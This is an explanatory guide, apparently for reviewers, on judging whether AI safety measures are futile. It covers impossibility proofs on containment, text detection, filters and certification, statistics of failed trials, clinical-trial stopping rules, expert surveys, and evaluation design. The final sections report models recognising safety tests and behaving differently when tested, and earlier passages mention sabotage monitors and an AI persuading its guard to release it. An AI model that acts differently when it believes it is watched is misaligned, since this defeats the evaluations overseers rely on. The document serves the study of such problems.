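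The finite memory of real computers offers little practical help in getting around the theorem. It does make the assumption about superintelligence strictly false, because no real machine can simulate every program. But checking such a machine exhaustively would take a very much larger computer, and someone would then have to check that computer too. A reviewer who finds a false assumption should check whether a more realistic one would make the measure any more feasible.

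*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues more broadly, from Turing's theorem and a related one by Kurt Gödel, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. CSER's comparison with people is a good answer to this type of argument. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program, but we can still predict some of what people do because they mostly act for reasons.

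The containment theorem rules out a scanner that could classify every possible AI program as harmless or harmful without error, so a reviewer should reject a proposal to build one. It doesn't rule out sandboxes, time limits or human approval of each action, because these don't depend on predicting what arbitrary programs will do. They may still fail, for instance if a machine persuades its guard to let it out. Alfonseca and colleagues raise that worry too, but it doesn't follow from their theorem. They also observe that people run billions of programs every day that haven't been proven safe, without disaster. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, which is reasonable, though computability theory cannot settle the question.

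### Detecting machine-written text

Proofs about detecting AI-written text set a numerical limit that a reviewer can compare with the figure in the measure's stated aim. A detector gives each text a score and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can do this.

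Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different two sources of text are. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap, for any test, between the probability that a machine text passes and the probability that a human text does. If 55 per cent of machine texts and 35 per cent of human texts have some feature, and no other feature or combination of features gives a larger gap, then TV is 0.2. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

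The other quantity, AUROC, measures how well a detector distinguishes machine text from human text. Lowering the threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more human ones. The ROC curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, for every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

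The limit follows in two steps. By the definition of TV, a detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can catch at most x + TV of the machine texts, and of course never more than all of them. The area under that ceiling, as x goes from 0 to 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At TV = 0.2 the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. If a teacher can accept wrongly accusing 1 per cent of honest students, the ceiling means that the best possible detector catches at most 21 per cent of machine-written essays. To catch 90 per cent at the same rate of false accusation, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

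The theorem holds for any two sources, but it doesn't determine the TV between them. To argue that detection will keep getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues have to assume that better models write more like people. They offer two experiments as evidence. In the first, they trained small networks of increasing size to imitate an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and TV fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with text from the web. There were too many possible texts to calculate TV directly, so they sorted words and word fragments into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. TV again fell as the model grew.

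This is weak evidence about current models. Sorting a vocabulary into five groups can only hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger. Developers also no longer train chatbots only to imitate human text, and a model that writes more fluently than most people could be easier to spot for that reason. A developer can also raise the distance on purpose with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their limit can then be close to 1.

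### What more text can do

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but argues that it has been applied to too little text. Someone checking whether a program runs a social media account, for example, can look at hundreds of posts. The relevant TV is then the distance between whole collections of posts, and it grows with the size of the collection.

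The feature from the earlier example shows how. Take 200 independent samples from one source. On average 110 of them will have the feature if a machine wrote them, and 70 if a person did. Call the collection machine-written if more than 90 have it. A standard inequality says that the chance of error is at most e^(−nδ²/2) in each direction, where n is the number of samples and δ is the TV for a single one. Here nδ²/2 = 200 × 0.04 / 2 = 4, and e^(−4) is about 1.8 per cent. The distance between the collections is therefore at least

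1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2) = 1 − 2 × 0.018 ≈ 0.96

A detector using the same feature on a single sample would wrongly flag 35 per cent of human texts and miss 45 per cent of machine texts. Those error rates add up to 80 per cent, and no single-sample detector can get the sum below 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine texts. With 200 samples, the sum is under 4 per cent.

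The two papers don't contradict each other, because they apply the same limit to different distances. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73 to 97 per cent when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one. They used fairly old models, though, and detecting text from a newer one may require many more passages. The required number of samples grows with 1/δ², so if TV for one sample is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same guarantee takes 20,000 samples instead of 200.

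The formula also assumes that the sentences are independent. Sentences in an essay resemble their neighbours, so in the worst case 200 sentences on ten topics could give a detector no more information than ten independent sentences would. For n = 10 and δ = 0.2, the formula guarantees nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences and find that a detector needs more text as dependence increases.

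Whether detection is futile therefore depends on who wants to use the detector. The theorem doesn't rule out detection for a platform that wants to find automated accounts and can wait for a few hundred posts, as long as the posts are reasonably varied and the distance is not tiny. For a teacher with one essay, if TV between machine and human essays is 0.2, no detector can meet the standard of catching 90 per cent of machine essays while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of human ones. That aim is conditionally futile, since a watermark or more of the student's work could change the answer. But nobody knows whether TV is 0.2, and it also depends on whose writing is used to represent human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study in which many detectors wrongly flagged essays by people writing in their second language. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier because of its poor accuracy,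 rather than because of any theorem.

### Recent claims about filters, tests and alignment

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gathers many of the newer impossibility results. Two of these results bear directly on common safety measures.

Ball and colleagues construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also identify settings in which filtering the model's answers is computationally infeasible. Proofs of this kind normally rest on unproven assumptions like those behind modern cryptography, which most computer scientists accept. Extending the result from these constructed models to the ones people use is less secure, but plausible, because a filter usually uses much less computation than the model behind it, and the model may be able to interpret messages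 that the filter cannot. Even so, the result implies that some harmful prompts will get through without establishing how many or how much work it takes to find them. A classifier meant to delay amateurs can still do that if some prompts get through. The theorem doesn't cover identity checks, because they don't depend on reading the prompt.

The other result, by Agarwal, assumes that a certificate must cover every input a system could receive. Checking a property across all those inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For simpler networks it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most experts doubt that one exists. Agarwal also shows that no finite number of observations can, in general, certify good behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Passing its tests therefore does not establish that a model is safe on all inputs. The result does not rule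 out narrower tests, such as estimating how often the model fails on requests like those that users actually send.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and says that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. This too is a preprint, and Yao was still checking the core theorems with proof-checking software when it appeared. The argument begins with a supposed paradox: developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but teaching a system those rules would require a comprehensive set of examples, which nobody can produce without the list. The premise about examples is doubtful, because people train networks to recognise cats without a comprehensive set of cats, though the networks make some mistakes. At most, the paradox rules out a system that learns the rules and never makes a mistake.

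Yao then offers five theorems. They assume that a system is flexible enough to fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that it counts as safe only with a proof that no input whatever leads to catastrophe. They also assume that society will tolerate less and less risk as systems become more capable, with the tolerated error approaching zero. None of the five does as much damage to practical measures as Yao suggests:

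- Safe systems make up a vanishing share of all possible systems. The same is true of numbers with finitely many decimal places among all numbers, and those are easy to find. Developers don't choose systems at random either.
- Checking safety is coNP-complete, which again means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet engineers have checked the designs of hardware and software for decades, as Yao acknowledges, although the general problem is hard there too.
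- Training would require abundant examples of rare disasters. That follows only if the examples have to be real. A developer can write requests for weapons without waiting for an attack.
- The rules of safety contain more information than any feasible network can store. This matters if the system has to follow every rule exactly. A cruder rule takes less room and blocks some harmless requests. Yao also calls safety "a highly compressible concept" elsewhere in the paper, which is hard to square with the claim.
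- Training a system to be more capable generally works against safety. This is a claim about what training methods tend to do, so a reviewer would want evidence from the method in question.

A model that gives the same harmless sentence in answer to every request is perfectly safe by Yao's definition, and anyone can verify that it is. The theorems can therefore only be about systems that are also useful. Yao says the results still hold when some error is allowed, but the paper uses ε in two ways. In one definition, ε is the share of inputs on which the system behaves unsafely, so a larger ε is more lenient. In another, it is how far someone may alter an input without making the system unsafe, so a larger ε is more demanding. Whether "non-zero error" means that a few failures are acceptable depends on which definition a theorem uses.

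Yao concludes that developers must limit what their systems can do, accept some risk they cannot eliminate, or find new methods. Every practical safety measure already involves accepting some risk.

Großmann's own thesis is broader and, in the details, more moderate. Großmann argues that alignment has no fixed target, because human values differ and change, partly under the influence of AI. Even when someone specifies a target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every setting, and systems that are each aligned may still do damage together, for example through competition. The argument about guarantees assumes open-ended use, and Großmann states that the mathematical results describe worst cases and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Despite the paper's title, Großmann also calls alignment an important form of risk control.

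Großmann overstates a result by Alfonseca and colleagues, describing it as showing that nobody can decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. The theorem is about the whole future course of an arbitrary program. A monitor that examines one proposed action, such as deleting a database, has a much narrower task. It may make mistakes, but not because of the halting problem.

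The table sets out what each of these results would mean for a reviewer if its proof is correct.

| Result | An aim it would defeat | An aim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | An efficient filter that blocks every harmful prompt, whatever model is behind it | A filter that makes an amateur's weapons project take 90 days longer |
| Agarwal | A finite set of tests that proves good behaviour on every possible input | Tests that estimate the failure rate on a known kind of request |
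| Yao | A method for proving, however capable the system, that no input leads to catastrophe | Making a catastrophe less likely, or limiting what the system can do |
| Großmann | A single certificate that a model is aligned in any setting, for good | Repeated checks as the model and its uses change |

### When a proof settles the matter

A proof makes a measure strictly futile only when the measure's stated aim is the guarantee that the proof rules out. If a developer proposes a set of tests to certify that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, whatever they type, the reviewer can reject the proposal without running any of the tests. If the developer then proposes a more modest aim, the reviewer should judge the tests against that aim.

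Results about computing time need more careful interpretation than results about undecidability. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and the system under review may not be one of them. Such a result is a strong objection to a plan to check every possible system within a week, but it has little bearing on a plan to check one small network designed to be easy to check.

Most safety measures have aims that no theorem addresses. For example, Anthropic forecast that public jailbreaks would work on at most one day in five. No proof shows whether a classifier can meet that target, so the reviewer has to look at how the classifier performs.

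## Judging from trials that a measure does not work

Suppose a company is developing software to watch its AI agents and raise an alarm when one sabotages the code it is working on. Engineers plant 100 acts of sabotage, and the software misses them all. Software that catches 3 per cent of sabotage would miss all 100 about one time in twenty, and catching 3 per cent might be worth paying for if the sabotage could cause a disaster. Reviewers who gave up on the software after this test, as many would, could therefore be rejecting a useful measure.

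### What a run of failures rules out

Let p be the chance that a measure succeeds in any one trial. The chance that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of failures would be a remarkable coincidence, so a long run is a reason to think that p is small. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p if it would make the observed run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

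(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for a side effect that no patient in a small study had. For n = 100, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.9705, so p could be as high as 2.95 per cent. A reviewer who always uses this formula will set the upper limit below the true rate in no more than 5 per cent of cases, which is what "95 per cent confidence" means here.

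The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, so for long runs the limit is about 3/n. People who monitor drug safety call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

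One success among 100 trials would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 per cent.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the measure has the same chance of working in each. If the engineers planted 100 versions of one trick, they have learned that the software misses that trick, which is closer to one failure than to 100. The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how long they followed the patients. The same questions apply to a report of no successes. For example, if a warning makes a would-be attacker give up before typing anything, the company's logs will not show it.

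### When 3 per cent is worth having

Whether a success rate of 3 per cent is worth paying for depends on the price and the stakes. Suppose that the software for catching sabotage costs $10 million a year, and that the first company considering it would otherwise face about $50 million a year in repairs from sabotage. Even at 3 per cent, the highest success rate consistent with the tests, the software would save the company only about $1.5 million a year, so the company can reject it.

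In the second company, sabotage has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Catching 3 per cent of the sabotage would save $30 million, three times the price of the software. A hundred failures are therefore not enough to reject the software, but they don't justify buying it either, because 3 per cent is the highest catch rate consistent with the tests and the true rate may be zero.

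The second company breaks even if the software catches 1 per cent of sabotage, since 1 per cent of $1 billion is $10 million. After about 300 failures in a row, the limit would fall to 1 per cent, and the company could reject the software on the evidence. Before the first trial, a reviewer can calculate the break-even rate from the stakes and the price, and then work out how many trials are needed.

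With larger stakes, the number of failures needed soon becomes impractical. A break-even rate of one in 10,000 requires 30,000 failures, which a company could manage with planted sabotage and automatic scoring but not with paid human attackers. An advocate can also describe a disaster so large that no feasible number of failures would count against the measure. A reviewer who hears this argument should ask what else the $10 million could buy, because a rival measure that has succeeded in trials could prevent the same disaster.

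### Stopping a trial halfway

Most measures succeed some of the time, so reviewers want to know whether a measure works better than doing nothing. Medical researchers test this with randomised trials, which compare patients who get a treatment with similar patients who do not. If early results suggest that a trial has little chance of ending in a positive result, researchers stop it "for futility".

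Researchers usually measure a trial's chance of success by its conditional power, the probability of a positive final result given the data so far. They calculate it from a test statistic, z, which is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. A trial usually counts as positive if z ends above 1.96, which would happen by luck in 2.5 per cent of trials of a useless treatment.

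Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

conditional power = Φ( (b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the share of the data already collected, and b = z√t is what those data have contributed to the final z. θ is the average final z that would result if the trial were repeated many times, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

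Suppose that z is 0.5 at the halfway point. The first half of the data has contributed 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 to the final z. The second half will add an unknown amount, which varies around its average with a standard deviation of √0.5 = 0.71. That average depends on how well the treatment really works. Two natural assumptions are that the current trend continues, in which case the average is also 0.35, and that the treatment works as well as the planners originally assumed. The planners made the trial large enough to have 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if their assumption is right. That requires an average final z of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, of which the second half supplies 1.40.

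| | Current trend continues | Original assumption is right |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first half | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average contribution of the second half | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Expected final z | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| Shortfall from 1.96 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| Shortfall in standard deviations | 1.77 | 0.29 |
| Conditional power | 3.8% | 38.5% |

Researchers often stop a trial if conditional power drops below a threshold of 20 per cent or less. They would stop this trial if they calculated conditional power from the current trend, but would continue if they used the original assumption with the same data. A sponsor who wants to save money can therefore choose the current trend, and an enthusiast can choose the original assumption, unless someone fixed the choice before the results came in.

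Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend using the original assumption for the main calculation, because early trends fluctuate a lot. They consider a trial with 90 per cent power, which would miss a real effect 10 per cent of the time if it ran to the end. If researchers check it six times and stop whenever conditional power on the current trend is below 20 per cent, they miss a real effect 31 per cent of the time. If they calculate conditional power under the original assumption instead, they miss it at most 12.5 per cent of the time, however often they check. However, *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that using the current trend identifies a useless treatment sooner. For a measure against a catastrophe, dropping one that works is usually a worse mistake than continuing to test one that doesn't, which favours the original assumption.

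A stopping rule set in advance can still be a bad one, as the LUME-Lung 2 trial of the cancer drug nintedanib shows. Its planners decided beforehand to consider stopping if conditional power on the current trend fell below 20 per cent. In March 2011, about halfway through the trial, it stood at 10 per cent, and the monitoring board recommended that no more patients enrol. The final analysis in 2012 nevertheless found that the drug delayed the progress of the disease, with a difference that chance alone would produce only about 4 per cent of the time. On the original assumption, conditional power at the time of the decision would have been 62 per cent. The choice of assumption was not the only cause of the reversal, because the interim figures came from the patients' own doctors and the final ones from central reviewers.

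Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and found that 58 per cent had no stopping rule set in advance. Only five mentioned conditional power as a basis for stopping. They still judged that most of the decisions to stop were probably reasonable, but warned that trials stopped for futility tend to underestimate the treatment's effect, because researchers are most likely to stop when chance has made the results look bad. The last recorded figures for an abandoned safety measure may be too pessimistic for the same reason.

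A trial can also become futile without casting any doubt on the treatment. In a trial of blood-thinning drugs for people with mild COVID-19, the planners expected between 4 and 8 per cent of untreated patients to die or suffer a serious complication. After 558 patients had begun treatment, only five had died or suffered one, and the researchers stopped the trial because it had no realistic chance of showing whether the drugs worked. Similarly, if a company tests a new safeguard for six months and almost nobody attempts the misuse it is meant to prevent, the company learns little about whether the safeguard works.

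Most automated tests of AI models don't need conditional power, because running the remaining prompts costs very little. It is more useful for slow, expensive trials, such as one in which paid attackers spend weeks on two versions of a safeguard. Even then, there can be a reason to continue a trial after it looks futile. Doctors used to give certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and according to Ortega‐Villa and colleagues, only strong evidence from a large trial could convince them that the drugs did harm. Similarly, if developers already widely rely on a safety measure, a trial that stops early with a vague negative result may not persuade them to give it up.

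### The classifier that OpenAI withdrew

In January 2023 OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), it flagged 26 per cent of AI-written texts and 9 per cent of human-written ones as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July that year because of its "low rate of accuracy".

How often a flag is right also depends on the share of texts that AI wrote. Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 100 of them.

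| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Human-written | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Of the 107 flags, 26 (24 per cent) are right, so about three in four flagged essays are by students who did nothing wrong. An essay without a flag still has an 8 per cent chance of being AI-written, only slightly less than the 10 per cent chance before the classifier was run. If AI had written half the essays, 74 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be right.

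For a teacher who wants grounds to accuse a student, the classifier was futile in practice by any reasonable threshold. But it did better than chance, flagging AI texts almost three times as often as human ones. If someone ran it on 100 long articles from one website, and its errors were independent, they could expect about 26 flags if AI had written them all and about nine if people had. The number of flags would therefore be fairly good evidence of whether AI or people had written the articles. OpenAI had named detecting automated misinformation campaigns as an intended use, alongside detecting academic cheating and chatbots that pose as people. The same test would have been less informative for short social media posts, because the classifier was very unreliable on anything under 1,000 characters.

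The reported rates may not reflect how well the classifier worked in ordinary use. OpenAI measured them on a "challenge set" of English texts, a term that usually means difficult cases, so the classifier may have done better on typical essays. It did much worse in other languages, and people could evade it by editing a text. OpenAI disclosed all this at the launch and advised against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision.

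The launch announcement gave both of the tool's error rates but set no minimum accuracy for keeping it available. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI learned something new in the following months or changed its mind about what it already knew. They could tell if OpenAI had published a threshold in January.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier but kept working toward the same aim. Its withdrawal notice said it was researching more effective "provenance techniques" for text, meaning methods that establish where a text came from. Watermarks are one such method, and they also avoid the theoretical limit on detection. OpenAI also committed to building ways for users to tell whether audio or images were AI-generated. These plans are consistent with a negative judgment of one design. The classifier's record gives no reason to extend that judgment to watermarks, because they do not depend on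 telling human and machine style apart.

### Asking experts instead

No trials exist for many AI safety measures, so reviewers turn to expert opinion. The most directly relevant survey is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024). They invited 303 experts to assess 27 mitigations from the literature, and 76 took part. The respondents' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required each measure and that developers carried it out well.

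The three measures with the most support were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, audits of models by outsiders before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of respondents agreed that these would be effective in each of the survey's four areas of risk, and more than 40 per cent included them in their preferred combination of measures. At least 91 per cent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Respondents had reservations about some, including unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model), which they said was too early in its development.

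These answers are useful evidence against strict futility. If a measure were impossible for some well-known reason, more than 9 per cent of specialists would probably object. Their comments can also suggest what a trial should look for. But the survey does not show which measures work in practice. Respondents had to ignore two common causes of failure, so a measure that developers carry out badly, or that achieves nothing unless every company adopts it, could still score well. Hardly any of the large-scale harms in question have happened, so the experts had few outcomes to learn from. Three-quarters of those invited did not answer, and nobody knows whether people who think the whole enterprise hopeless are over-represented among them.

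Surveys of this kind also tend to produce approval for nearly everything. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 statements on what leading AI companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. A company that can adopt only ten of the practices would get little help from this result in choosing which ones.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, more recent survey on mitigation as a whole. In late 2025, 272 experts answered questions in three rounds, seeing each other's answers and reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate assuming no additional measures and another assuming "pragmatic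 and cost-effective efforts" by companies and governments. With those efforts, the average estimate fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6 to 7 per cent for competition between developers. No average estimate fell below 5 per cent.

So these experts believe that mitigation as a whole would help a good deal but still leave a lot of risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the efforts brief, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Their figures therefore cannot show which measure is responsible for the improvement, or whether any one measure contributes nothing. The researchers call for a further study to rate measures individually.

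### Measures tested in a weak form

A trial of a weak version of a measure may be little evidence about a strong version. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a disputed example. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later, Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong for one of the trials, in which patients on the high dose had declined more slowly than those on a placebo.

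One proposed explanation for the trials' opposite results is that too few patients had received enough of the drug. Biogen changed the rules during the trials so that more people could go up to the full dose. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29 per cent of patients reached full dosing in the successful trial and 22 per cent in the other. This seven-point difference is a weak explanation for opposite results, and it was proposed after the results were known. In the unsuccessful trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo, and *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* concludes that this should temper confidence in the drug.

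AI safety measures are often unfinished when they are first tried. OpenAI called its classifier a work in progress, and "too nascent" describes unlearning as it stood in 2024. A reviewer should therefore record which version failed, how much effort went into it and which model it was tried on. But advocates of any failed measure can say it was unfinished, since they can always imagine a stronger version. A fair reviewer has them state before the trial what they would accept as a full-strength test. For example, if they agree that a monitor trained on 10,000 examples is a proper test, they cannot say after it fails that it needed 100,000.

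### Verdicts that make themselves true

In medicine, a judgement that treatment is hopeless can create evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose ten in every 100 patients with some injury would survive with full treatment. Doctors believe the injury is almost always fatal, so they withdraw treatment from 80 of the 100, all of whom die. Two of the 20 they keep treating survive. The hospital's records now show a survival rate of 2 per cent, and doctors who consult them will be even quicker to stop treatment. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, fear that AI tools trained on such records would learn the same mistake.

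*The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* (Karam, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in scores that help doctors decide when further transfusions cannot save a badly bleeding patient. The developers of one score, for patients aged 60 or over, reduced the bias by leaving out everyone whose treatment doctors had withdrawn. In the example above, that would give two survivors out of 20, the correct 10 per cent. In a real hospital, it could make the survival rate too high, because doctors are more likely to persist with the patients who look strongest.

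When people give up on an AI safety measure, they usually stop gathering evidence about whether it works. Suppose that a company decides unlearning is hopeless and reassigns the researchers. If a reviewer five years later takes the company's lack of success with unlearning as confirmation, the reviewer is mistaking an absence of trials for a series of failures. Without trials, the company cannot rule out any success rate, even 100 per cent. Expert surveys can hide this lack of evidence, because respondents who know of no successes may rate the measure poorly, and funders who read the ratings may decline to pay for the trials that could produce one.

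A measure can also appear to fail because people expected it to. If engineers think a filter is bound to lose to attackers, they may stop updating it. New attacks then get through, and the filter's results become as bad as the engineers expected. To judge the filter itself, a reviewer would have to exclude results from when nobody was maintaining it, much as the developers of the transfusion score excluded patients whose treatment had ended. If that leaves too few trials to judge by, a small team could maintain the filter on part of the company's traffic and compare the results with those from the rest.

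## Deciding whether an evaluation can still inform a decision

An evaluation does not prevent harm by itself, so it is futile if no possible result would change the decision it is meant to inform. Decision theorists would say such an evaluation has no value of information. Developers have also halted evaluations because running them caused harm, which is a separate objection from futility.

### What a pass is worth

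Suppose a company estimates a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous, and its rules allow release only if that chance is below 5 per cent. Safe models pass its test 95 per cent of the time, and dangerous models pass 30 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models, 100 of them dangerous. The last column shows the results if dangerous models recognise the test and pass it 90 per cent of the time.

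| | Dangerous models pass 30% of the time | Dangerous models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 90 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 30/885 = 3.4% | 90/945 = 9.5% |
| Chance of danger after a failure | 70/115 = 61% | 10/55 = 18% |
| Decision after a pass | Release | Hold back |
| Decision after a failure | Hold back | Hold back |

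The company can release a model that passes the original test. Once dangerous models recognise the test, the company would hold the model back whatever the result, as it would without a test.

What matters is the ratio of the two pass rates. By Bayes' rule,

odds of danger after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of dangerous models / pass rate of safe models)

The odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9 before the test, and release requires odds below 1 to 19. The ratio of the dangerous models' pass rate to the safe models' pass rate therefore has to be below 9/19, or about 0.47. Since safe models pass 95 per cent of the time, the test can justify release only if fewer than 45 per cent of dangerous models pass.

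The decision also depends on the starting estimate. If the company had started at 5.2 per cent instead of 10, a pass on the weakened test would have lowered the chance to 4.9 per cent and permitted release. A company that wants to release can get this result by lowering its starting estimate, so a reviewer should have that estimate in writing before the test.

Nobody knows with any precision how often dangerous models pass an evaluation, because developers have few confirmed examples to test. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the evaluation catches it, but a model that became dangerous in some other way may be harder to catch.

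A test can also be futile because nobody would act on its result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this concern about the biology results for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that the biologists' work with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed the decision. A reviewer can ask the decision-maker for that number before the test begins. If the decision-maker can't name one, the test is not informing the decision.

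### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model in February to describe its abilities and risks, gives a clear example.

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had been using rule-out evaluations to establish that its models fell below this threshold. These are tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that cannot finish a few hours of research work cannot do a researcher's whole job, but one that can may still be unable to run a week-long project. The test is therefore informative only as long as models do badly on it.

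Opus 4.6 did well on most of Anthropic's automated tests. In one, the model had to speed up low-level code, and Anthropic had set the bar at a 300-fold improvement, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools), more than twice its result with the standard one. Anthropic concluded that the automated tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, and said it would probably discontinue them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff instead.

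The model also saturated Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, scoring about 100 per cent on one of them. Anthropic said it could no longer use those benchmarks to track progress. But its safety policy defined no formal threshold for hacking, so even a good test would not have informed a formal decision.

One biology test still left room for models to improve. Experts with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic would treat an average below 1.8 as a warning, so the result is still evidence that the model is not that dangerous. However, the threshold used to be 4.5, and experts using the previous model had averaged 5.6. Anthropic says the lower threshold better reflects the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into laboratory work. That may be right, but it also means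 that a model now has to perform much better before the result counts as a warning.

Evaluations continued to saturate after Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's later risk assessment, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated.

### Models that recognise the test

The Opus 4.6 card also contains the full statement explaining Apollo Research's decision not to give a formal assessment of the model, which had so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January, and expected that better experiments would take significant time. The statement, which Apollo co-wrote, concludes that the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

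Apollo found no egregious misalignment but did not report this as a pass. In the terms of the worked example, it judged that well-behaved and badly behaved models were about equally likely to produce that result, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of the same model for three working days and did report results, finding no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked it which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, up from 72. A tester who counted only the model's remarks would conclude that awareness had fallen. The Institute warned that awareness complicates its findings.

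The problem affects models from more than one company. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A test result can still be useful when the model recognises the test. Its usefulness depends on whether recognition changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction. Infobae reports that in Hsu and Arnesen's study of OpenAI's models, the models remarked on being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, but in only 5 to 23 per cent of comparable real uses. A model heeded warnings 61 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about heeding them, but 23 per cent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

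A test can also be futile because it fails too many safe models. Suppose that in the worked example dangerous models still pass 30 per cent of the time, but confusion about the test's purpose cuts the pass rate of safe models from 95 to 60 per cent. A model that passes then has a 30/570, or 5.3 per cent, chance of being dangerous, and the company still may not release it.

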